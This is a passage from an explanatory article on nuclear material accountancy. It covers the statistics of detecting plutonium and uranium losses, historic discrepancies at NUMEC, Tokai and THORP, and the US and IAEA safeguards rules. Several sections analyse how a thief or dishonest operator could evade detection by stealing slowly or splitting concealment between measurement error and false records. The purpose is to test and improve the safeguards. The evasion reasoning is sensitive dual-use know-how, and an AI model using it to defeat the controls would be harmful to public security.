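where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. If M equals the threshold, the detection probability is exactly one half. To reach 95%, the curve has to move a further 1.645 sigma, so M must be 3.29 times sigma-MUF. Anyone who knows a plant's sigma-MUF can multiply it by 3.29 and get the smallest loss that the accounts will detect with 95% probability and 5% false alarms.

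The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Its outside advisers recommended in the 1970s that inspectors have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting such a loss, with a false alarm rate below 5%. This requires the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (sigma-MUF) to be no more than about 2.4 kg.

### The Rokkasho calculation

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this test in 1990 to Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to treat 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller assumed one stocktaking a year and a measurement error of 1%, the international standard for such plants at the time. One per cent of the yearly plutonium throughput gives a sigma-MUF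 of about 75 kg. Multiplying this by 3.29 gives 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

The formula also gives the chance that the yearly balance would reveal smaller losses.

| Plutonium removed over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | About 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | About 31 | 95% |

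A thief who took 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm that year from 5% to about 6%. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence of such a theft, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely in a year when 8 kg is taken as in a year when nothing is. A manager who thought such a theft very unlikely before the alarm should think it nearly as unlikely afterwards.

The alarm goes off when the measured shortfall passes 123 kg, and a true loss of 246 kg will set it off 95% of the time. Lyman is therefore not quite right to describe 246 kg as the loss needed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. Even with this correction, the method is still inadequate, because 123 kg is enough for about 15 bombs.

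For a plant of this size to detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, better instruments would have to cut its error from 1% of throughput to about 0.03%. Lyman found that in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1% at reprocessing plants, as it had when Miller wrote. Smaller plants do much better. Bonner and colleagues consider a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year (800 kg of plutonium) with an error of 0.5%. Its sigma-MUF is 4 kg, above the 2.4 kg limit, but by the formula it would still detect the loss of 8 kg about 64% of the time.

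The IAEA knew that large plants could not meet its goal. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes how the agency adopted a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on the loss existing instruments could be expected to detect. By this standard, a large plant would pass if its accounts could reveal a loss of 246 kg. Lyman notes that the term had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. Some saw this as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suggests that it may have been a way to conceal how poorly the method performed, though he gives no direct evidence of the motive.

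The calculation covers only accounting. Inspectors also seal tanks and mount cameras over spent fuel pools, and these measures may catch a thief whom the material balance would miss. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that seals and cameras cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, because it has so many pipes, valves and pumps. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, leave such measures out of their own calculations because the probability that they will detect a theft is so hard to quantify.

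### Accepting more false alarms

A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also produce more false alarms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lyman argued that the extra false alarms were worth tolerating, since people had come to accept them from airport security. Kuperman and colleagues (Lyman among them) later warned that false alarms interrupt production, and that experience suggests operators who get too many start to ignore the alarms or even switch off the equipment.

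Accepting more false alarms, as Lyman proposes, would hardly help a plant like Rokkasho detect a loss of one significant quantity (8 kg). If the managers accepted a false alarm every five years instead of every twenty, the chance of detecting the loss would rise from 6% to 23%, but there would be a 20% chance of an alarm even if nothing were missing. The bell curves with and without the theft overlap almost completely, so no threshold can separate them. The proposal makes more sense for a smaller plant or a larger theft, where the curves are further apart.

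### Taking stock more often

More frequent stocktaking reduces the measurement error in each balance, because less material passes through between counts. A plant with Rokkasho's throughput handles about 144 kg of plutonium a week, and a 1% error on that is 1.44 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 4.7 kg, well below the 8 kg that makes up one significant quantity. Miller concluded that weekly balances could detect the abrupt loss of that amount.

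However, a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Staff have to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve any anomalies, so a plant that did this every week would never produce anything. With near-real-time accounting, the plant keeps running while instruments estimate how much material is in the tanks and pipes. Annibal dates the first trials at commercial reprocessing plants to 1980, at Tokai in Japan and at Dounreay, and describes balances calculated as often as once a day. The weekly figure of 4.7 kg does not include any error in these estimates of the stock. Lyman regards that error as the main uncertainty about the method, as do Kuperman and colleagues, because instruments that read radiation from outside a vessel are often less accurate than chemical analysis.

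More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. In Annibal's example, a gain or loss of more than two sigma triggers an alarm, which gives a single balance a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. Over 20 independent balances, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60%, and the threshold must rise to about three sigma to bring it back to 5%. The same correction for 52 weekly balances in the Rokkasho example would raise the smallest detectable loss from 4.7 to about 6.8 kg. This is still less than a significant quantity, so the method still works if the stock estimates are good enough.

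All of this assumes the thief takes the 8 kg in one week. A thief who spread it over a year would take 154 grams a week, about a ninth of the weekly sigma, and no single balance would look odd. Smirnov stole gradually like this at Luch, never taking more than the plant's monthly loss allowance would cover.

Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed that monthly balances do not detect slow theft better than yearly ones, although some specialists in the 1980s expected them to. According to a summary by Sandia National Laboratories, the most powerful test for a loss spread over a fixed period in an unknown pattern uses only the balance for the whole period. A plant that must detect a slow loss within three months cannot raise its maximum detection probability by taking monthly balances or by dividing itself into smaller accounting areas. The result originally covered only random errors, but Burr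 and Hamada later extended it to systematic ones.

Monthly accounts contain more information than a yearly total, but they can be worse at detecting theft because the thief can respond to them. A thief who knows the accounts can take more in the months with the largest errors and less in the others, so that no month stands out. The monthly tests must also share the permitted 5% of false alarms, which makes each test less sensitive. Against a thief who takes everything at once, or who knows nothing about the accounts, frequent balances may well be better. They also show sooner roughly where and when a loss occurred. Annibal cites a study by Jones which found that carefully designed near-real-time accounting was only marginally worse than traditional accounting in the worst case of slow loss, and was likely to raise the alarm much earlier.

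### Adding up weak evidence

A plant that already takes frequent balances can test them together instead of one at a time. The simplest way is to keep a running total of MUF from the start of the year. Random errors partly cancel in the total while a steady loss accumulates. But the uncertainty of the total grows with every balance added, so the test becomes less sensitive as the year goes on. Annibal notes that a potential thief could easily plan around this weakness.

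Page's test, which statisticians first developed for quality control in factories, is more flexible. The accountants divide each MUF by its sigma to get a standardised value x, and keep a score S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − K)

The running total S triggers an alarm when it passes a limit H. Subtracting an allowance K each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Because S never falls below zero, a run of apparent gains in the spring cannot offset a theft in the autumn.

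Suppose that K is 0.25, H is 5, and seven monthly balances give standardised values of 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, −0.2, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4. None reaches 1.645, so testing each month separately would find nothing. The score after each month is 0.85, 1.5, 2.55, 2.1, 3.35, 3.9 and 5.05, so the alarm sounds in the seventh month, when the score exceeds H.

A K near zero works well for detecting a slow loss, and a K of about 3 for an abrupt one. The accountants then use simulation to find the H that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. Since they cannot know whether a thief will take material slowly or abruptly, Annibal recommends running two Page's tests side by side, one with a small K and one with a large K.

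Bonner and colleagues simulated 13 tests on a year of monthly balances, with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. They varied how strongly the errors in different months were correlated. When most of the error is random error in measuring the stock, errors several months apart are almost uncorrelated. When most of it comes from a bias in measuring receipts and shipments, every month has the same error. The table gives the detection probabilities for a slow loss of 0.3 sigma every month and for an abrupt loss of 3 sigma in the sixth month. The "best possible" test assumes its designer already knows the pattern of the theft, so no real test can beat it.

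| Loss and test | Correlation between distant months near 0 | Correlation 0.33 | Correlation 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss: each month separately | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Slow loss: running total | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Slow loss: two Page's tests | 74% | 10% | 8% |
| Slow loss: best possible | 82% | 15% | 11% |
| Abrupt loss: each month separately | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Abrupt loss: two Page's tests | 99% | 76% | 98% |

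With nearly independent errors, the pair of Page's tests is remarkably good. It finds three-quarters of the slow thefts, where tests of single months find hardly any. With a strong shared bias it finds 8%, and even a test designed around the actual theft would find only 11%. A steady bias of a few hundred grams a month looks exactly like a steady theft of the same size, so a cleverer test can't tell them apart. The plant has to reduce the bias. (The losses are multiples of each case's own sigma, so the columns do not show which plant would be better at detecting the loss of a given number of kilograms.)

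These probabilities also depend on the accountants knowing their own errors, which they have to estimate from limited data. When Bonner and colleagues allowed the estimates to be substantially wrong, the chance that the running total would detect a loss spread over four months ranged from 11% to 92%. With the paired Page's tests, the chance stayed above 96%, which is a good practical reason to prefer them.

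A slow leak of data would pose a similar problem for an AI company. If the normal traffic out of its network varied independently from day to day, the small excesses from a leak would add up to a clear signal. But if the traffic drifted upwards for months as the business grew, the company could mistake the leak for part of that growth.

### Records that balance too well

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator keeps honest records. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic considered an operator who wants to divert material and knows that inspectors will examine his records. He can leave the records alone and hope that the loss is too small to distinguish from measurement error, falsify them so that MUF comes out at zero, or do some of each.

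To guard against falsified records, inspectors independently measure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's figures. For each group of items, they multiply the average difference by the number of items in the group. They add up these totals, subtracting those for shipments and closing inventory, to get a statistic called D, which estimates how much the operator's false or mistaken figures have distorted MUF. Inspectors can subtract D from MUF to get their own estimate of how much material is missing, written MUF − D.

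The IAEA manual illustrates this with the plant that should have had 700 units left. In each row of the table, the operator has removed 100 units. The example assumes that the inspectors measure everything without error, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
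| Shipments overstated by 20, closing inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening inventory understated by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Opening inventory understated by 100, closing inventory by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

The last operator fears that inspectors will notice the false opening figure, so he also understates the closing inventory, hoping they will blame the difference on a badly calibrated instrument. MUF − D is still 100, as it is for every mixture of the two methods. The manual therefore recommends a single test of MUF − D over separate tests of MUF and D, since the single test is more likely to detect a given loss. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic had kept the tests separate, arguing that inspectors want to see at once whether a problem lies in the balance or in the operator's data.

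In real inspections D also has errors, since inspectors measure only a sample and their instruments are imperfect. One of the manual's examples is a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. If the inspectors trusted the operator's figures, sigma-MUF would be 3.3 kg of plutonium, and the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 11 kg. With MUF − D, the standard deviation is 4.6 kg and the detectable loss is about 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities. The inspectors give up some sensitivity so that they don't have to depend on the operator's honesty. At the manual's other example, a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel, the detectable loss is about 19 kg of uranium-235, well within the IAEA's goal of 75 kg for that material. Accounting can therefore work even against a dishonest operator if the goal is large enough.

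Inspectors can compare only what they are allowed to measure. If an operator removes material before the inspectors arrive and never declares it, D will not reveal the removal. An operator may also falsify its declarations a little at a time. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, adapts the sequential tests for MUF to a series of MUF − D values so that inspectors can look for slow falsification as well as slow loss.

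### Inspection as a game

Measurement theory usually assumes that errors are accidental, but a thief can study the test and choose the theft it is least likely to detect. Avenhaus and others therefore turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the operator wants to take 8 kg. He could empty four cans and leave them on the shelf with their old labels. An inspector who opened 50 cans at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the four. The operator could instead take 80 grams from every can. Every can the inspector opened would then be falsified, but it would be only 4% short, and a quick measurement might miss the difference. The inspector therefore needs a rough check on many cans to catch large falsifications and an accurate measurement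 of some cans to catch small ones. The IAEA's sampling plans include both.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic apply the same reasoning to the whole system. The operator wants to divert a total amount M and decides how much to hide in the measurement errors and how much to cover with false data. The inspector has a fixed allowance of false alarms and decides how to divide it between the MUF test and the D test. For each division, the inspector works out the operator's best reply, the one with the lowest chance of detection, and then picks the division for which this lowest chance is highest. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call the result the guaranteed probability of detection, because the operator cannot lower it by splitting M differently.

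The guaranteed chance of detection may be much lower than the chance calculated by assuming that the operator won't split the theft between two methods of concealment. Suppose that both tests have a standard deviation of 5 kg, that their errors are independent, and that the inspector divides a 5% false-alarm rate equally between them. An operator who takes 15 kg and hides all of it in the measurement errors will set off an alarm about 86% of the time. If he hides half in the errors and covers half with false data, the chance of an alarm falls to about 54%.

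An international inspector can reasonably assume a capable opponent, because a state that diverts plutonium controls the plant, its records and its experts. The IAEA manual states this assumption and bases inspection plans on treating every false entry as deliberate, although most are probably mistakes. It also reports that game theory and the other methods of planning inspections give much the same results, so the choice of method matters less than whether planners allow for an adversary.

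A dishonest employee usually has fewer options than a state. A technician who handles one tank may not know the plant's sigma-MUF or be able to alter the shipping records, so the guaranteed probability is likely too pessimistic for him. An employee who keeps the accounts is much closer to the opponent in the game. The plant's managers can defend against him with D, which they can calculate if a second person measures some of the material independently. Smirnov did both the weighing and the bookkeeping at Luch, which apparently had no second set of measurements to compare with his.

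## What accounting found at working nuclear plants

In the spring of 1965, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) was closing out a large government contract and could not find all the uranium. The company had made nuclear fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, since 1959, and its president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had worked on the reactor of the first nuclear submarine. Federal agencies investigated the loss on and off until the early 1980s but did not establish whether somebody had stolen the uranium or the plant had lost it as waste.

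### How NUMEC lost track of its uranium

The government owned the uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, supplied the material, and NUMEC had to pay for whatever it lost. The General Accounting Office (1967), as the GAO was then called, traced this arrangement to a 1955 decision. The AEC had considered making private firms follow rules on accounting and security, but decided it didn't need to because it expected prudent businessmen to look after such valuable material and severe criminal penalties to deter thieves.

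Under this policy, a firm could settle a loss by paying for it. NUMEC eventually closed the contract by returning some more uranium and spending about $929,000. The AEC's price was roughly $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, so the 25 kg in a significant quantity would have cost about $300,000. That charge might have worried a careless manager, but it would hardly have deterred a government that wanted a bomb.

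AEC inspectors had known for years that NUMEC's accounts were poor. After their first survey, in 1960, they told the company to set up controls that would show where in the plant losses occurred. In 1961 the AEC wrote that it was pleased with the improvement. A closer inspection in 1962 found incomplete ledgers, no stocktaking for more than a year, and still no way to trace a loss to a part of the plant. After a one-day visit in February 1963, the AEC called the company's performance "very commendable". The General Accounting Office noticed that detailed surveys kept finding much the same serious weaknesses, while the short visits between them led to compliments. Because the AEC had never set definite standards for private firms, its inspectors mostly made suggestions.

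NUMEC received about 1,013 kg of uranium-235 under a contract to make material for a nuclear rocket. It delivered 713 kg as finished product and owed the AEC the other 300 kg. During a stocktaking in September 1964, 88 kg of uranium was found missing from the job. The AEC postponed the follow-up audit so that NUMEC's new accounts officer could settle in, and later cancelled it because too much time had passed. When inspectors measured the stock again in April 1965, they found a shortage of about 53 kg of uranium-235.

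NUMEC would not accept that figure. It believed that about 700 used filters in storage held a substantial amount of uranium, but said that measuring them accurately would be extremely expensive. It proposed that, until it could process the filters, it would record their contents as the difference between what it had received and what it had shipped. The books would then have balanced no matter what had happened to the uranium. The AEC rejected the proposal. NUMEC also dug up two pits where it had buried waste and recovered about 7.4 kg.

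In November 1965 an AEC team tried to add up every loss since the plant had opened, and arrived at 178 kg of uranium-235. The team used the plant's records and some estimates of its own to attribute 84.2 kg to known causes such as liquid waste and stack discharges. It could not explain the remaining 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities. The total loss was 1.2% of the plant's receipts, a smaller share than the 3% that the Luch institute later allowed itself. The team considered the loss larger than other companies' losses, but not unexpectedly so.

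Nobody could narrow the loss down further. Foremen collected slips when uranium moved between parts of the plant, but did not always keep them. During a strike in early 1964, supervisors destroyed many of the production records in a clean-up, apparently by accident. The company had also mixed scrap from different jobs. On the rocket contract it returned more uranium by weight than it had received, but that uranium contained 67 kg less uranium-235, so some of it must have come from jobs that used less enriched uranium. The General Accounting Office could not tell whether the missing uranium had disappeared during the rocket job or over years of work on other contracts.

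Better records alone would not have caught a dishonest owner, who could falsify them. In February 1966 the AEC's staff told its commissioners that a company working with a foreign government could in theory ship out more uranium than it recorded. According to the minutes, quoted by Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, the accounting system was "based upon a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and so might not reveal a deliberate and systematic diversion.

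### Diversion to Israel, or waste

The suspicion that the uranium went to Israel came largely from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Around 1968, the agency reportedly collected environmental samples near Israel's Dimona nuclear complex that contained uranium enriched to 97.7%. Only the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium that rich. This material went into fuel for the US Navy, and NUMEC processed some of it. The fuel the United States had openly supplied to Israel was enriched to 93%.

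Such a match would be hard to explain innocently, and *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (Gilinsky, 2013) calls it potentially the most decisive evidence. But the laboratory results are still secret. Only one document in Mattson's collection mentions the Portsmouth match. It is a note by Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, about what two government inspectors told him in 1978, and the passage Mattson quotes doesn't give an enrichment level. The 97.7% figure also doesn't fit well with the rocket contract, whose uranium was about 93% enriched, although the missing uranium may have come from other jobs.

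The rest of the evidence concerns NUMEC's Israeli contacts and its opportunities to export material. Shapiro met Israeli officials often, several of them intelligence officers, and NUMEC had a joint venture with Israel's atomic energy commission to irradiate food. The venture sent large shipments to Israel, and the US AEC did not track how much nuclear material companies exported. In September 1968 four Israelis visited Apollo. NUMEC's request to the AEC described one of them, Rafi Eitan, as a chemist, but he was a senior intelligence officer who had organised the capture of Adolf Eichmann. NUMEC said the visitors had discussed small plutonium-powered generators. The visit cannot explain the 1965 shortage, though the plant's losses were still growing in 1968.

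One former employee told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen workers loading what looked like canisters of highly enriched uranium onto a truck one night in 1965, with a shipping order for Israel. He said a manager had threatened to fire him if he talked. By then he had a grievance against the plant's new owner. It is unclear why the FBI dropped the matter. Shapiro, who died in 2016, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

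Charles Keller, who led the outside oversight of NUMEC's accounts for the AEC's Oak Ridge office, thought the plant had probably lost most of the uranium through sloppy work. The company called the rocket job "an extremely dirty and dusty process", and nobody had done anything quite like it before. Keller also thought that removing even 50 kg would have taken a great deal of collusion. The regulator's staff later concluded that removing that much would have been relatively easy, and the need for collusion is a much weaker objection if the owner was involved. Keller admitted that if he were a thief, he would have chosen a plant with handling and bookkeeping as careless as NUMEC's.

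Both sides can cite the plant's later history. Gilinsky reports that Apollo lost more than 2% of its highly enriched uranium during the ten years up to 1968, mostly under the original management, and less than 0.2% in the following ten years. The drop could mean that a thief had left, or that new owners ran a cleaner plant under the stricter rules that the AEC had begun to introduce in 1967. Theft is a less likely explanation for the rise in recorded losses from 178 kg in October 1965 to about 260 kg by the end of 1966, because the AEC was then examining the plant more closely than ever and a thief who took more would have run a greater risk of being caught. NUMEC attributed the rise to a larger volume of work.

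When a later owner took the plant apart, workers recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 from equipment and structures and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the floors and walls. Gilinsky points out that the total shortage had by then reached 463 kg, so 337 kg was still missing, although some writers took the 126 kg to be the missing uranium. Some of the recovered uranium may also have been part of the losses that the AEC had already explained in 1965, so subtracting it from the unexplained amount could count it twice.

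Gilinsky, who sat on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when the CIA briefed it in 1976, considers theft by Israel proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Mattson calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible, which seems more accurate while the CIA's findings remain secret. FBI agents told the GAO in 1978 that there was "no substantive proof of a diversion", according to FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, but the FBI and CIA had refused to give the GAO the documents it needed to check. All the evidence that points specifically to theft comes from outside the accounts, which would show the same 93.8 kg shortage whether the uranium had been taken to Israel or caught in a filter.

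Some of the missing uranium may still be found. NUMEC and its successors buried radioactive waste near Apollo between 1960 and 1970, and the US Army Corps of Engineers began digging up the 44-acre site on 7 April 2026 (Byrne, 2026, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Begins Excavation at Shallow Land Disposal Area*). Robert Alvarez, a former Department of Energy adviser who doubts the diversion theory, told Thomas (2017, *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*) that nobody could calculate a proper balance for the plant until the site was dug up. The excavation could take a decade and involve up to 100,000 tons of waste. Even if all 337 kg were there, it would make up only a few parts per million of that waste, so the Corps would have to estimate the amount from samples, with the same kinds of error the AEC faced.

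### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

Large discrepancies have also appeared at plants where few people suspected the operators of wrongdoing. The Japanese company PNC opened a plant at Tokai in 1988 to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Its staff soon noticed plutonium powder sticking to the insides of the gloveboxes. Engineers call this holdup, and it complicates accounting because the powder is still in the plant but nobody can weigh it.

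PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory built an instrument to measure the holdup from outside the gloveboxes by its radiation, with an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the 15% uncertainty came to more than 10 kg, so the instrument could not rule out the removal of a significant quantity (8 kg). The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly, but PNC resisted.

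Lyman reports that the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg, so most of the plutonium had been where PNC said it was. But the check took more than two years from the public disclosure, while the IAEA's goal for this kind of material is one month. Just under 10 kg could also still exceed a significant quantity.

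According to press reports in the 1990s, Tokai also held fuel scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Moisture and other impurities caused measurement errors of 10 to 50% on the dirtiest scrap. With 150 kg of plutonium and an error of only 10%, a thief could have taken about 49 kg before the measurements had a 95% chance of revealing the theft. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure accurately. Lyman could find almost no information about its results.

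The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different problem, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod. The sender estimates the amount, and the plant measures it only after dissolving the fuel. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since opening in 1977 than senders had estimated. This was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed, and about 25 significant quantities.

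A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. These explanations are plausible, and decay certainly removed some of the plutonium. But Lyman wondered how Japan had arrived at such exact amounts, since waste and old fuel tubes are among the hardest things in a plant to measure. The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

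Finding more material than expected can also be a bad sign. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the workers dismantling it had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach 39 kg. Kuperman and colleagues describe this as an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, though the difference of 31 kg is closer to four. A thief could have taken the extra plutonium without creating a shortage in the accounts, because nobody had recorded it. Inspectors had found a smaller surplus at Apollo in 1964, when some of NUMEC's scrap accounts contained more uranium than the company had declared.

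### The leak at THORP

On 17 February 2005 an audit of Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Kuperman and colleagues attribute the figure to Sellafield's mixed-oxide fuel plant, but Lyman, writing in 2005, gives it for the whole site. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield, said the figure did not mean anyone had removed plutonium. It added that the statistical controls at THORP, its large reprocessing plant, were "the most advanced in the world".

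At the time, THORP was leaking dissolved spent fuel from a feed pipe that had failed in mid-2004. The pipe led to one of the two tanks where staff measured incoming material. By the time BNFL found the break, 83.4 cubic metres had escaped, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The leak is a useful test of the accounts because it removed a known and very large amount of material from the process, and nobody was trying to hide it.

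Material accounting did provide the first warning of the leak. Several of the safety instruments that should have revealed it were faulty, but in March 2005 staff in the safeguards department noticed that the plant was measuring less material than the senders had declared. By then the leak had gone on for about eight months. At a steady rate, it would have carried away a significant quantity roughly every ten or eleven days. BNFL needed another month to confirm the cause.

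Lyman compares the delay with the one-month goal for detecting the loss of separated plutonium. The IAEA's three-month goal for irradiated material may be the fairer standard, because the liquid still contained the intensely radioactive waste from the fuel. THORP missed both goals. Euratom inspectors had access to the plant's accounts and apparently ran their own statistical tests on its data, but they do not seem to have noticed the leak any sooner.

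In 2001, officials from BNFL and Euratom told an IAEA conference that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL's own review said the accounting system was designed for overall balances, not for tracking material in anything like real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. The leak's location is a partial excuse, because liquid that escaped on its way to the measuring tank had probably not yet been recorded by the plant as a receipt. The frequent balances further along could therefore have looked normal. Only the comparison with the senders' estimates would have shown the loss, and those estimates are rough. A clever thief would look for a similar place to take material, before the first good measurement.

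The leak was also an easier test of accounting than a real theft would be, because an employee would take far less than 190 kg and might alter the records. But the employee would have to carry the plutonium past guards and radiation monitors, whereas the leaked liquid never left the site.

### From charging for losses to detecting them

The AEC began to give up its 1955 policy in May 1966, three months after its staff had described the presumption of honesty. In January 1967 it approved rules requiring firms with more than a minimum amount of material to submit written accounting procedures to the AEC and take inventory at least once a year. It also told its inspectors to ask what had caused a loss and whether the amount made sense. Previously, they had mainly checked that firms reported their losses accurately.

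In 1987 the NRC, which had taken over the regulation of private plants, went much further by requiring them to monitor material during processing, so that they could notice a loss promptly and work out where it had happened (NRC, 1995). The rules are still in force in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987). They apply to firms that are allowed to hold at least five "formula kilograms", which means 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. Both amounts are a quarter or less of the IAEA's significant quantity.

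For each step of its process, a plant must run a statistical test with at least a 95% chance of detecting the sudden loss of five formula kilograms. It has three working days to do so for the material most readily usable in a bomb, and a week for the rest. Staff must also investigate any discrepancy in a process step that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations. For sealed containers, they check a random sample large enough to have a 99% chance of revealing a loss of five formula kilograms across the plant. They have three working days to do this in ordinary work areas and 30 days in vaults.

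These demands are realistic because each test covers one process step over a few days, and so involves much less material than a yearly balance for a whole plant. But smaller and more frequent balances do not make gradual losses easier to find. The rules require plants to analyse trends in their test results, but do not specify how likely that analysis must be to detect a gradual loss.

The plant takes inventory every six months, and the standard error of the result must stay below 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the material the plant has handled in that time. For an active inventory of 1,000 kg of uranium-235, the standard error can be almost 1 kg. Managers have to investigate a shortage only if it exceeds three standard errors, so they could legally ignore a shortage of nearly 3 kg. That is about an eighth of a significant quantity and about twice what Smirnov stole at Luch.

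Several of the requirements correspond closely to what had gone wrong at Apollo.

| Requirement in the current US rules | Practice at Apollo in the 1960s |
|---|---|
| Stocktaking at least every six months | None between March 1961 and May 1962 |
| Signed documents for every transfer between areas with different custodians | Foremen did not always keep the transfer slips |
| Scrap from different sources kept apart until staff have accounted for it | Scrap from several contracts mixed together |
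| Hard-to-measure scrap recovered within six months of the end of the accounting period | About half the uranium stock in scrap residues in spring 1967 |
| Accounting staff independent of production | Production foremen held the records of internal transfers |

The rules also do not assume that employees are honest. A plant's checks must be able to detect false records made by an employee in any position, and collusion between a member of the accounting staff and someone with responsibilities in both accounting and physical security. But the rules exclude reactors and spent-fuel reprocessing plants, so an American equivalent of THORP would not have to meet these requirements.

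The stated objective of the IAEA's agreements with governments is instead the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons, and deterrence through "the risk of early detection". Governments keep national accounts using figures from operators, and inspectors check some of those figures. The agency is not responsible for detecting theft by employees, though better national accounts should help an operator notice it. It aims to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated form, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Where the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no secret nuclear activities, it may relax this schedule and make fewer accounting checks. By 2010 it was doing this in 47 countries. Kuperman and colleagues worry that the agency is giving up the checks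 that would reveal a loss at a declared plant.

Even Rokkasho, a new plant with a fully cooperative government, cannot meet the goals. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project there, acknowledged in 2006 that an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8% would still be far too large. One of the plant's systems for estimating plutonium in the process has an error of 6%. Johnson recommended short-notice inspections to compensate for the weak accounting.

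The American aid to plants in the former Soviet Union paid for better accounting as well as better physical security. Even if the aid explains the fall in known smuggling after 1995, the fall doesn't show how much was due to better accounting and how much to guards, locks and radiation detectors at the exits.

### Who decides that a discrepancy is innocent

The government's conclusion that nobody had stolen the uranium at Apollo rested partly on its decision not to look for evidence of theft. In February 1966 Seaborg told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted because there was no evidence or suspicion of a crime. An AEC team questioned NUMEC's employees, but Gilinsky writes that the lawyer in charge made sure it took no written statements and pursued no sign of illegal activity. The FBI did not investigate because the AEC had advised it that poor accounting probably explained the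 missing uranium. Ten years later Attorney General Edward Levi read the file and told President Ford that, because the FBI had not investigated, his department could not say there was no evidence of a crime.

Gilinsky thinks the commissioners were less worried about a theft than about the criticism their nuclear power programme would face if the loss became public. Managers at other plants had similar reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. To check, PNC would have had to stop production and cut open its gloveboxes. BNFL had called its methods the best in the world. It is easy to attribute missing material to dust, waste or a bad instrument, but checking that explanation can cost $100 million.

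Innocent explanations are also usually right. PNC's missing plutonium was mostly in the gloveboxes, and THORP's was in a pool of leaked liquid. A manager who has seen many discrepancies traced to dust and clerical errors reasonably expects the next one to have the same cause, but he would expect the same if the material had been stolen. BNFL's statement of February 2005 was correct in that nobody had stolen the plutonium, but the company made it without knowing that a pipe had been leaking for months.

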